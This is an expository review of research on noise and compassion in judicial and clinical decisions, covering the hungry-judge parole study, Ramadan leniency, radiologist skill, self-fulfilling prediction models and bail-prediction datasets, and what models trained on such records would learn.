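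Danziger and colleagues suggest that deciding case after case tires judges, and that tired judges choose the easier option of refusing the prisoner's request and leaving things as they are. Refusing does seem to be less work, since unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable ones, and the written verdicts averaged 47 words, compared with 90. But the researchers did not measure tiredness or mood, and every break gave the judge both food and rest, so the paper does not show that hunger was the cause, although the name "hungry judge" implies it.

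If fatigue is the right explanation, the leniency at the start of a session may reflect a fresh judge's willingness to do the extra work of a release rather than compassion. The judges and their advisers had not noticed any pattern. Of 16 board members asked how the order of cases affected rulings, 15 said it had no effect, and none picked the description that matched the data.

### Prisoners without lawyers

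The fatigue explanation holds only if prisoners heard late in a session were no weaker candidates for parole than those heard early. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They examined the original data, collected another 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed lawyers and a parole judge, among others. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last.

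Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported in their letter that prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one (quoted in Chatziathanasiou, 2022, *Beware the Lure of Narratives*). They also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first.

Legal representation cannot explain the whole decline. Even if every session began with represented prisoners and ended with unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%. Something else, such as lawyers saving their weakest cases for last, would have to account for the rest.

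Danziger and colleagues replied that the order of cases and the meal breaks still predicted the rulings when they added legal representation to all their models, and when they left out the postponements. They found only 43 occasions on which a lawyer had more than one client on the same day. That is less than one a day, too few to create the peaks after meals. They also denied that the board grouped cases by prison, although they had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

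The reply shows that legal representation doesn't explain the whole effect. But, as Chatziathanasiou points out, it doesn't report how much the effect shrank once the models included representation. According to the original paper, the time a prisoner's lawyer arrived nearly always determined the prisoner's place in the queue, which leaves unclear how the board placed prisoners without lawyers.

### A simulated judge who never tires

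Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never gets tired or hungry could produce much of the same pattern. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order. As in the real data, 36% deserved a favourable ruling, and favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average, compared with 5.21 for unfavourable ones. In one version the times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes.

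The simulated judge works for up to 60 minutes at a time. She can tell roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. If it would run past the limit, she takes her break and hears that case first in the next session. The time of day doesn't affect her rulings.

Suppose *r* minutes remain. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of favourable cases short enough to fit into that time, and *U*(*r*) the share of unfavourable ones. Of the cases that fit, the proportion with a favourable ruling is

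$$\frac{0.36\,F(r)}{0.36\,F(r)+0.64\,U(r)}$$

With 15 minutes left in a session, nearly every case can be finished, so 36% of the cases heard are favourable. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones, and the favourable share drops to about 13%. With three minutes left, it is about 6%. Cases that don't fit go to the start of the next session, and an unusually high share of them deserve a favourable ruling, about 48% of those too long for the last five minutes.

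Case length also affects which cases come late in a session. The average case takes six minutes, so judges usually hear about ten in an hour. A session reaches a 13th case only if most of its cases were short, and short cases were mostly refusals.

Danziger and colleagues dropped the last 5% of cases in each session because few sessions lasted that long. Glöckner found that this made the fall in favourable rulings steeper, because the case on which time runs out is more likely to be a long, favourable one. Dropping these cases created a fall of about 15 points even for a judge who had no idea how long the next case would take, provided that favourable rulings tended to follow one another, as they did in Israel.

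Glöckner acknowledges that his explanation is incomplete. His simulated sessions start at about 45% favourable rulings, while the real ones started at 65%. The high success rate in the first case of the day is also hard to explain, because a judge is unlikely to hold a case over from one day to the next. Danziger and colleagues also say that the judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner estimates that scheduling could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points. He could not test this on the real rulings, because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access to the data would not let them share it.

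His second reason for doubting that fatigue explains a fall from 65% to 5% is the size of the fall. It equals almost two standard deviations, and psychologists already call 0.8 large. When 23 laboratories together tested whether mental effort weakens people's later self-control, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations and indistinguishable from zero. Chatziathanasiou quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who joked that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". A long day in court is more tiring than a laboratory task, but it would have to be enormously more tiring to produce a fall from 65% to 5%.

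### New rulings from the same boards

Two of the original researchers later studied new data from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyses 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, including the last cases of each session. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. With controls, each later place in the queue lowered a prisoner's chance by about 1.4 percentage points, or 14 points over ten places, compared with the nearly 50 points implied by the 2011 model.

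Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners heard later had lawyers less often, as the critics had said, but the other 11 characteristics they checked did not vary reliably with the order of the hearings. The decline remained when they compared only prisoners with the same kind of representation. They also tested several predictions of Glöckner's explanation, that judges aim for a certain session length, and found little evidence that this was the main cause.

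The strangest result is that each later place in the hearing queue raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point. Meier and colleagues infer that early release prevents reoffending. For prisoners whose parole depended on their place in the queue, they estimate that release cut the chance of return by 64 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. A reduction that large is possible only if at least 64% of these prisoners would have returned without parole, compared with 42% of all the prisoners in the study. A simple comparison of paroled prisoners with similar ones who were refused gives a difference of only 12 points.

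The researchers think the effect may be unusually large for prisoners on the borderline of getting parole. But if weaker candidates tended to come later, they would also have returned to prison more often, whatever the board decided. Early and late prisoners were similar on recorded facts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the data contain no transcripts and so omit the mitigating circumstances raised at the hearings. Officials told the researchers that the prison service set the order at random, which is hard to reconcile with the original paper's account of lawyers' arrival times.

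Other evidence is mixed. Meier and colleagues cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly on hot days and when short of sleep after the clocks changed, though Chatziathanasiou notes that the legal scholar Holger Spamann disputes the temperature finding. Plonsky and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the Israeli pattern among asylum judges, who were less likely to grant applications they heard earlier in the day. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta re-analysed the original Israeli data and reproduced the decline, but they also found that judges were more likely to grant a request if they had just granted one, which did not fit a model in which judges drift towards the status quo. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study that found the opposite, with a favourable decision making the next one less likely, as if judges thought a refusal was due.

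The decline within a session is probably real in these Israeli boards, since it appeared in two sets of rulings. But the second set comes partly from the same researchers and is also confidential, so outsiders still can't check it. The decline is probably much smaller than the famous figures, and nobody has established its cause. Lawyers still cite the original study, but now with more care. For example, the law paper *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites it in a footnote that also directs readers to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's criticism.

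Chatziathanasiou is mainly concerned with how people use the study in debates about artificial intelligence in courts. When critics warn that algorithms may be biased, supporters often answer that judges send people to prison because they are hungry. He thinks this answer misdescribes the problem an algorithm would have to solve and damages trust in the courts. He reports that German far-right politicians have used the study to demand less money for judges and longer sentences for criminals.

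He goes further and concludes that there is no hungry-judge effect. That conclusion is too strong, because Glöckner's simulation shows only what could have happened, and the 804 newer rulings had not persuaded anyone either way when he wrote. But his advice would be sound even if the effect were real. A court worried about tired judges could give them more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest, without handing any decisions to a machine.

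### Judges who fast

Hunger seems to have had the opposite effect on judges in Pakistan and India. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) covers about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges over 50 years. During Ramadan, observant Muslims eat and drink nothing between dawn and sunset. The length of the fast depends on how far north the court is, and it changes from year to year because the Islamic calendar moves Ramadan through the seasons. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so fasting judges are unlikely to have received easier ones.

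Muslim judges acquitted defendants around 40% more often during Ramadan than at other times, according to The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, and each additional hour of fasting made an acquittal 10% more likely. Non-Muslim judges showed no such increase.

The extra acquittals do not seem to have been careless. Mehmood and colleagues report that higher courts heard fewer appeals from these decisions and reversed fewer of them, and that reoffending did not increase. The reoffending result is more reassuring, because reoffending should have risen if the judges had been freeing dangerous people. Appeals could fall just because acquitted people have no reason to appeal, and a higher court can't reverse a decision that nobody appeals.

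It is hard to blame hunger for the Israeli refusals if the judges who went longest without food were the most lenient. The comparison is imperfect, because choosing to fast for a ritual is different from waiting for lunch. Mehmood suggested to reporters that the ritual's idea of clemency might explain the leniency, a little like the Christmas spirit among Christians. The researchers also speculated that fasting improves mood and thinking.

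Suppose two men face the same charge on the same evidence, and a judge acquits the one she tries during Ramadan and convicts the one she tries a month later. The difference between the verdicts is noise, because the date has nothing to do with either man. Her leniency could still be compassion, if the first man's poverty moved her and she would have ignored it in another month. The noise would then be in the timing of her compassion. If Ramadan only put her in a better mood and she gave everyone the benefit of the doubt, her leniency would have little to do with anyone's hardship.

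One way to distinguish compassion from mood is to check who received the extra acquittals. Compassion would be the better explanation if they went mainly to defendants who were poor, ill or supporting a family, while an equal increase for everyone would point to mood. Mehmood and colleagues found that bias against outsiders did not grow, so the judges do not seem to have been more lenient only toward their own group, but this is consistent with either explanation.

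Acquittals are also an awkward measure of mercy, because a verdict should depend on whether the prosecution has proved its case. A judge who acquits a man out of pity, while believing he is guilty, breaks the rules in a way that shortening his sentence would not. She might stay within the rules if pity only made her take a real doubt more seriously.

The study cannot show whether judges decide better during Ramadan or the rest of the year. Mehmood thinks the ritual helps them reach the right decision. According to Phys.org's *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), the judges he interviewed in Pakistan all told him that during Ramadan "we are too lenient", but he was unsure whether they considered this a bad thing.

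### Birthdays

Meier and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which Chen and Philippe found that judges are more lenient on defendants' birthdays. Unlike Ramadan, a birthday is a fact about the defendant. A judge who notices it may feel it is cruel to send someone to prison that day, and leniency for that reason is a kind of compassion.

It is also noise, at least to anyone who thinks that people who commit the same crime should get the same sentence whatever day the court hears their cases. The hardship lasts a day, while a shorter sentence may spare the defendant weeks. The judge means to be kind, but who benefits depends on the hearing date. A fact about the defendant can also influence a judge without any kindness being involved. In another study that Meier and colleagues mention, judges gave longer sentences to defendants who shared the judge's first initial.

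### What a model would learn from these records

A model trained to imitate the Israeli rulings would learn different things depending on whether its builder included each prisoner's place in the queue and whether he had a lawyer. If all other recorded facts were equal, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's figures imply that a model without information about lawyers would give every prisoner about a 28% chance of a favorable ruling, the average across all prisoners. With that information, it would give prisoners with lawyers a 35% chance and the rest 15%.

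The second model is more accurate, but it learns to refuse people who have no lawyer. Part of that 20-point gap may reflect compassion, since a lawyer can tell the board about a hardship, such as a dying mother, that the prisoner would not have thought to mention. The model would then treat having a lawyer as a sign of hardships missing from the data, and it would give 15% to a prisoner whose mother was also dying but who had no lawyer.

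Now suppose the builder includes each case's place in the queue but not whether the prisoner has a lawyer, and that prisoners without lawyers always go last. The model learns that late cases usually fail. If a lawyer gets stuck in traffic and his client is heard at the end, the model gives the client a 15% chance of success, although the delay made no difference to the judge.

A builder who believed in the fatigue explanation might include the place in the queue during training and then score every prisoner as if he were first. This would imitate a fresh judge, but only if fatigue really caused the decline:

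| Why late requests fail | What a late place tells the model | Result of scoring everyone as first |
|---|---|---|
| Judges get tired | The judge is tired | A fresh judge's decisions |
| Prisoners without lawyers go last | The prisoner has no lawyer | Everyone counts as represented |
| Judges hold long cases over | The case is short, so probably a refusal | About 45% of requests granted, when the judge would grant 36% |

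The model could predict past rulings equally well in all three situations, so the builder could not tell from its accuracy which one he was in. If he does not know, it is safer to leave each case's place in the queue out of the model's inputs. The model then learns an average over early and late cases, including any refusals that came from tiredness.

The date matters in a similar way for the Ramadan cases. Suppose Muslim judges acquit 20% of defendants in eleven months of the year and 28% during Ramadan. A model trained without dates predicts about a 20.7% chance of acquittal for everyone, so Ramadan leniency raises each defendant's predicted chance by less than one percentage point.

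A model given the dates of Ramadan and told which judges are Muslim can reproduce the full increase. A model given only the calendar month would become inaccurate, because Ramadan comes about 11 days earlier each year. If the training data covered three years in which Ramadan fell in spring, the model would still predict more lenient decisions in spring a decade later, when the judges were fasting in winter. A court could also score every defendant as if it were Ramadan, which would spread the leniency evenly over the year, but someone would first have to decide that judges are right during Ramadan and too harsh the rest of the time.

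Leniency on defendants' birthdays would have little effect on a model trained on past sentences. To detect it, the model would need both the hearing date and the defendant's date of birth, not just their age in years. Among 100,000 sentences, only about 270 would fall on a birthday by chance. If those sentences were 10% shorter, the average prediction of a model that couldn't identify birthdays would fall by less than 0.03%.

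## Clinicians: threshold, skill and the withdrawal of life support

Doctors also disagree about similar cases, but researchers can sometimes find out who was right. They can check whether a patient sent home with a cough had pneumonia, but not whether a prisoner deserved mercy. Medical records therefore offer a way to test the assumption that a judge who is more lenient than her colleagues must have different values.

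### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists in American veterans' hospitals who examined chest X-rays for pneumonia. Some diagnosed it much more often than others, even though patients were assigned to them more or less at random. The usual explanation would be that they had different *thresholds*, with some reporting pneumonia on weaker evidence. A radiologist who dreads missing a case would set a low threshold and accept more false alarms.

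Chan and colleagues found that the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also tended to miss more cases. A missed case was a patient who left without a diagnosis and soon turned out to have pneumonia. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed pneumonia most often would miss the fewest cases.

Suppose a share *S* of each radiologist's patients have pneumonia, and she diagnoses a share *D* of all her patients and misses a share *M*. Her correct diagnoses *C* and false alarms *F* are then

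$$C = S - M, \qquad F = D - C = D + M - S$$

Random assignment makes *S* about the same for every radiologist. A radiologist with a higher *D* and a higher *M* than her colleague therefore makes fewer correct diagnoses and raises more false alarms. A lower threshold alone can't explain this, because it would turn some misses into correct diagnoses, so she must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

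Poor skill can also make a radiologist look cautious. In an invented example, two radiologists each see 100 patients, ten of whom have pneumonia. Both consider a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, so both diagnose whenever the chance of pneumonia is above one in six. They sort their X-rays like this:

| Radiologist | Suspicious | Doubtful | Clear | Diagnosed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
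| More skilled | 10 (9 ill) | none | 90 (1 ill) | 10 | 1 |
| Less skilled | 8 (4 ill) | 20 (4 ill) | 72 (2 ill) | 28 | 2 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses the patients she is unsure about because one in five of them is ill. She has exactly the same values as the more skilled radiologist, but someone who saw only the number of diagnoses would think she was more anxious to protect her patients.

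The estimates of Chan and colleagues are consistent with this. Radiologists seem to consider missing a diagnosis worse than raising a false alarm, and less skilled radiologists respond by setting lower thresholds for diagnosis. Differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

The other 61% is not a measure of the radiologists' values, because thresholds can also differ when one doctor fears a lawsuit or another overestimates how common pneumonia is. The 39% itself comes from a fitted model, and Chan and colleagues claim only that skill and preferences can be "partially identified", meaning that the data narrow down the possibilities, but not to a single one.

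They also estimate that improving skill would work better than giving everyone the same guideline. In the example, if the hospital ordered the less skilled radiologist to diagnose ten patients, as her colleague does, she would pick the eight suspicious ones and two of the doubtful ones. She would then miss between five and six sick patients on average instead of two. Level noise would disappear, but more people with pneumonia would go home untreated.

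The same reasoning applies to bail. If a judge jails more defendants than a colleague with similar cases and still has more missed court dates, she must be worse at choosing whom to jail, whatever her values. The New York figures don't show this pattern for whole groups of judges, since the stricter groups did prevent missed court dates, but individual judges within a group could still differ a good deal in skill. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers can go badly wrong if they assume lenient and strict decision-makers differ only in their preferences.

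A doctor who often admits patients outside the guideline might be compassionate. She might also be unable to tell which of them will get worse, and admit the doubtful ones to be safe. If the patients she sends home come back seriously ill more often than her colleagues' patients do, lack of skill is at least part of the explanation. If fewer come back, she probably has a lower threshold for admission, but fear of blame could produce that as easily as compassion.

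A model that imitates the less skilled radiologist would learn to diagnose as ill all 20 patients she was unsure about, even if the X-rays contain enough detail to show that 16 of them are healthy. Her caution made sense only because she could not see that detail. Some of the leniency in court records may have a similar cause. A judge who can't tell two defendants apart may give both the benefit of the doubt, and a model trained on her decisions would copy that leniency even if it had enough information to distinguish them.

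### Deaths that follow a decision

After a cardiac arrest or a severe brain injury, a patient may lie unconscious on a ventilator for days while his doctors and family decide whether to continue life support. They may stop because the doctors expect him never to wake up, because his family says he would not have wanted to live like this, or because it seems cruel to go on. He usually dies soon afterwards, and the database records the same outcome whatever the reason for stopping.

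It is hard to say which decision about life support is lenient. Releasing a defendant is plainly milder than jailing him, but either continuing or withdrawing life support can be merciful, depending on what the patient can still experience and what he would have wanted.

A model trained to predict death learns how readily the local doctors withdraw life support, along with the patients' medical condition. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from a share *w* of patients with the same recorded facts, all of whom then die, and a share *d* of the remaining patients die anyway. The model learns

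$$P(\text{death}) = w + (1-w)\,d$$

Two hypothetical hospitals have identical patients, 60% of whom would die even with continued life support. One hospital withdraws it from 80% of them and the other from 30%, and for simplicity neither choice depends on a patient's chances. A model trained at the first hospital predicts a 92% risk of death, and a model trained at the second predicts 72%. Each forecast is correct for its own hospital, but a family wants to know the risk of death if life support continues, which is 60%.

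The builder could leave out everyone whose life support was withdrawn, which would give the right answer in this example. But real doctors presumably withdraw support more often from patients who look worse, so the patients left in the data would have better chances than those removed, and the model would overestimate patients' chances. Bail researchers face the same difficulty with jailed defendants, but they can compare judges who received similar cases. Comparing hospitals is less reliable because ambulances do not assign patients to them at random.

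A model that predicts death is both an outcome model and partly an imitation model here, because clinicians' decisions produced many of the outcomes. For example, a family may say that their father would never have wanted to live on a machine, and the doctors let him die. That decision may have been merciful, but his death slightly raises the predicted risk for the next patient with the same brain scan, who may want every possible chance.

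### How a harmful model can stay accurate

If doctors act on such a forecast, they may make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem mathematically. Its example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer, not life support. A medical centre wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model, trained on past patients, predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

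The centre might not notice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose it has equal numbers of both kinds of patient. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. After the change, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. The usual check is the AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died. With ties counted as half, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients the model ranked lower now die more often.

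The reverse can happen too. If a treatment was hurting the patients with the worst forecasts, withdrawing it would help them, the gap between the groups would narrow, and the AUC would fall. The centre might then scrap a model that was saving lives. For a policy of treating only patients with good forecasts, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means:

| Practice before the model | AUC afterwards | Effect on patients |
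|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Rises | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Falls | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Rises | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Falls | Harmful |

These results do not depend on how accurate the model was on the old data. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that a model could be harmful and have a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually large.

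Van Amsterdam and colleagues considered a second check, calibration, which compares predicted and actual rates. In the radiotherapy example, the model had correctly given patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival. Since its introduction, only 20% have survived. Checking calibration would reveal this change but not whether it was for the better, because a model that saved lives would also make its own predictions wrong. They prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

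The theorem implies that a perfectly calibrated model could reinforce undue pessimism about life support. Suppose the hospital that withdrew support from 80% of its patients installs a model trained on its own records, and its doctors carry on as before. The forecast of 92% stays perfectly calibrated. By van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition, the model does no harm, because they measure harm against the previous practice, which has not changed. But that practice may have been too pessimistic, and the doctors' own decisions helped to produce the statistic that now seems to justify it.

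The analysis doesn't fit intensive care exactly. It assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no fact. It also judges a policy by one outcome. If that outcome is survival, the analysis counts it as harm to withdraw a ventilator from a woman who would have survived on it, even if she had refused in writing to be kept alive by machines. Her wishes are an omitted payoff, like a defendant's sick child in bail data.

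Still, clinicians do use forecasts to decide which patients are not worth treating aggressively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with poor forecasts. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical software focuses on predictive accuracy.

They would prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compares patients' outcomes. For life support, the trial would also need to record what patients or their families wanted, since judging by survival alone would count every withdrawal as a failure. They also recommend models that predict what would happen under a particular treatment. "This patient has a 60% risk of death if life support continues" would be a more useful forecast than "92% of patients like this die".

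### Working out beliefs from test orders

More ambitious methods, called inverse methods, infer from doctors' decisions what the doctors were trying to achieve, and some also infer what they believed. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) applied an inverse method to the records of 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research study. At visits six months apart, each person took a cognitive test, and doctors decided whether to order an MRI brain scan.

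Hüyük and colleagues assumed that a doctor thinks of each patient as being in one of three states: normal, mildly impaired or suffering from dementia. Her belief *b* is a set of three probabilities, which she revises after each result. She may revise them wrongly, for example because she overestimates how reliable a test is. Each possible action *a* has a typical belief *μ<sub>a</sub>* that goes with it, and the closer her own belief is to that point, the more likely she is to choose the action:

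$$\pi(a\mid b) = \frac{e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_a\rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta\lVert b-\mu_{a'}\rVert^2}}$$

The number *η* measures how consistently she chooses the nearest action. When *η* is zero, she chooses at random. The program receives only the test results and the orders, and uses them to estimate her starting belief, how she revises it, the typical beliefs and *η*.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of being normal, 40% of mild impairment and 10% of dementia. The typical belief is 30%, 50% and 20% for ordering a scan, and 80%, 15% and 5% for not ordering one. Her belief is closer to the first, so under this rule, with *η* at 10, she orders the scan about 72% of the time.

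Hüyük and colleagues estimate from their fitted model that 6.5% of the patients were diagnosed late. Their doctors put off a scan that most doctors would have ordered, and when they finally ordered it, the result made them nearly certain that the patient was deteriorating. One of these patients could have been diagnosed 12 months earlier. The researchers also estimate that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the doctor's mind much.

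These figures are uncertain for two reasons. First, the model predicted scan orders with an AUC of only 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. A neural network that copied the orders without modelling any beliefs scored 0.61, so the more understandable model was almost as accurate, but neither predicted the orders well. Second, research studies often schedule scans in advance, so some of the "decisions" may reflect a timetable.

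A doctor might also delay a scan out of kindness, because the patient is terrified of the machine or has said that she does not want to know. The data contain neither fact, so the method would count her diagnosis as belated. Hüyük and colleagues say they describe how a doctor effectively behaves and do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions.

They also tried the method on a simulated doctor who believed that a test missed fewer cases than it did. She declared patients healthy once she was about 90% sure, and the method recovered that threshold. A rival method, which assumed that her beliefs about the test were correct, imitated her decisions fairly well but estimated her threshold at only about 70%, because it treated her mistake about the test as a willingness to take risks. However, the simulated doctor reasoned in the way that the successful method assumes, and real doctors may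 not.

### Mistakes that look like values

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), a related study, makes a bolder assumption. It lets the investigator specify the goal a doctor ought to pursue and then infer how the doctor falls short of it. It measures how reliably she picks the best action, whether she is too optimistic about what she knows, and how readily she changes her beliefs.

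In their simulation, half the patients are ill and each test is right 70% of the time. A doctor loses 1 point for each test, earns 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. An unbiased doctor declares a patient ill after three positive results in a row, when the chance of illness is about 93%. Two biased doctors do so after two, when the chance is about 84%. One overestimates how strong the evidence from each result is, while the other reads the results correctly but requires less evidence.

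Jarrett and colleagues first analysed both doctors with ordinary reward inference, the best-known inverse method, which assumes that the decision-maker reasons perfectly and attributes everything she does to her goals. It estimated that the first doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.70 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the second 2.60 times, a difference well within the margins of error of about 0.3. Both doctors appeared to mind wrong diagnoses less than they should, although the simulation gave them the same goal as the unbiased doctor. Jarrett and colleagues could tell the two biases apart with their new method, which was given the goal.

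The same mistake could make a judge's error look like compassion. If she releases a risky father because she underestimates the danger, ordinary reward inference can explain the release only as a sign that she places great value on his freedom.

Fixing the goal creates the opposite problem. When Jarrett and colleagues applied their method to the Alzheimer's records, they deducted 1 point for each scan and gave the doctor 2.5 points for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's state. They then estimated *β* for different groups of patients. A low positive *β* means that doctors were optimistic, and a high one that they were close to neutral. It was 3.86 for all patients, but about 602 for carriers of a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, 921 for women and 2,265 for people over 75. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that doctors were markedly less optimistic about these groups, which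 agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk.

That interpretation is reasonable, but it assumes that a scan is equally burdensome for every patient. Lying still in a scanner is harder for a frail woman of 85 than for a healthy man of 60. If doctors took this into account, their scan orders for older patients would follow a different pattern. The method could only attribute that pattern to a difference in optimism, flexibility or readiness to change their minds, so the doctors' compassion would appear in the results as a bias.

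An investigator can avoid this only by letting the cost of a scan vary with the patient, and then needs another assumption to separate the doctors' values from their mistakes. Jarrett and colleagues accept that nothing useful can be inferred from behaviour alone, and a general proof supports this. The method is most helpful when people already agree on the goal and want to know how well doctors pursue it, but whether doctors acted out of compassion is a question about the goal itself.

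### Hospice, resuscitation and intensive care

Doctors' decisions about hospice referrals, do-not-resuscitate orders and admission to intensive care have more to do with comfort and suffering than an MRI order does. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on any of these decisions and then tested whether it had learned compassion. Chan and colleagues, van Amsterdam and colleagues, and the two studies of Alzheimer's records did not test for compassion either.

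Each kind of record would have its own difficulty. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, generally pays for hospice only if doctors certify that the patient is likely to die within six months. A doctor who refers a suffering patient out of pity therefore has to present the referral as a forecast, much as a Californian parole commissioner has to present a release as a judgment about danger. An order not to resuscitate often follows the patient's request, so a model trained on such orders would partly learn what patients want rather than what moves their doctors. Intensive-care admission depends on whether a bed is free, so a doctor may turn away a patient she would have admitted the day before. Unless the data include the number of empty beds, she will seem to have changed her mind about who should be admitted.

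## Models that read case texts, and whether sympathy moves them

A model that reads judgments can use facts that nobody planned to record, such as a judge's mention that an applicant's wife is ill. A hospital can add a column for empty beds to its records, but nobody could list in advance every hardship a defendant might mention, so a court can't add a column for each one.

### Bail decisions from Indian courts

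Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *HLDC*, collected 912,568 Hindi documents from the district courts of Uttar Pradesh. Nearly a third concerned bail. They used software to split each bail document into the facts and arguments, the judge's summary and the result, and dropped about half because the software had split them wrongly, leaving 176,849. A model then predicts from the facts and arguments alone whether the judge granted bail.

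The researchers removed names, places and gender from the text. They also removed the judge's name, because it correlates with outcomes and a model could simply learn which judges are lenient. But certain local words appear mostly in a few districts, so a model could still partly identify where a case came from and learn how strict the courts there are.

*Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (Barman, Roy and colleagues, 2024) reports 93% accuracy on Hindi documents from 20 districts of the same state. It presents this as an improvement on Kapoor and colleagues' earlier results, though the two sets of documents differ. As in Harris County, the accuracy figure means little unless we know how often the courts granted bail.

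Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, gathered a later dataset of 150,430 bail judgments from five Indian High Courts, and its grant rate is known. They used phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to summarise each judgment under fixed headings, such as the incident, the applicant's age, health and criminal record, and the arguments on each side. They then trained phi-4 to predict the outcome from the summary.

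Before this training, phi-4 got 47% of the outcomes right. Training on the cases raised this to 65%, and adding the text of the relevant laws raised it to 79%. But the courts granted 76.7% of regular bail applications and 72.9% of applications for anticipatory bail, which protects people who expect to be arrested. Always guessing that bail was granted would be right about 75% of the time across the whole dataset. Srivastava and colleagues say their gold-standard test set is 100 cases annotated by legal experts. If the 79% comes from those cases, its margin of error is about eight points either way, and the model may be little better than always guessing that bail was granted.

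The summaries are also short, averaging fewer than three sentences on the arguments for bail, so they may omit much of what a lawyer said about the applicant's family.

Applicants aged 65 or over got bail in 84.1% of cases, compared with 67.7% of those aged 18 to 30, which could reflect compassion. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that judges may have seen older people as less likely to flee, or may have felt more humanitarian concern for them. But young people also made up more than half of those accused of rape or kidnapping, which would lower their grant rate whatever judges felt about age. Comparing applicants of the same age and offence, with and without a serious illness, would give better evidence of compassion.

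Only 34.2% of the judgments give a usable age. Judges may be more likely to mention that an applicant is 70 when they are about to release him, which would make the recorded difference between old and young applicants larger than the true one.

### What judges choose to write down

Judges wrote these documents after reaching a decision, so the same problem affects every hardship in them. A judge has a reason to mention an applicant's sick child when granting bail, and to leave the child out when refusing it.

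Suppose courts grant bail to a share *g* of applicants with a sick child. Judges mention the child in a share *a* of the grants and a share *b* of the refusals. Among the judgments that mention a sick child, the share granting bail is

$$P(\text{granted}\mid\text{mentioned})=\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)b}$$

In an invented example, 100 applicants have a sick child and 40 of them get bail, the same rate as for everyone else, so the child makes no difference to the decisions. But judges mention the child in all 40 grants and in only 10 of the 60 refusals, so 80% of the judgments that mention a sick child grant bail. A model trained on these judgments would learn that a sick child doubles an applicant's chances. It would even pass the test of changing a single fact, although the judges' sympathy affected only what they wrote.

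Wording can reveal the outcome as well. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, describes two studies that predicted decisions of France's highest civil and criminal court with 97% and 98.6% accuracy. He suspects the models recognised the court's drafting style. When the court rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the argument with "alors selon le moyen que", and when it overturns the ruling below, it writes "alors que". A model can use this difference to predict outcomes without learning why appeals succeed.

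Using words spoken before the decision avoids much of this problem. Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) transcribed 1,659 parole hearings from Kentucky and Nevada for *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, rate the prisoners' words on a ten-point scale for qualities such as remorse and evasiveness. Human assistants who sorted a sample of the hearings into high and low remorse agreed closely with the model's ratings.

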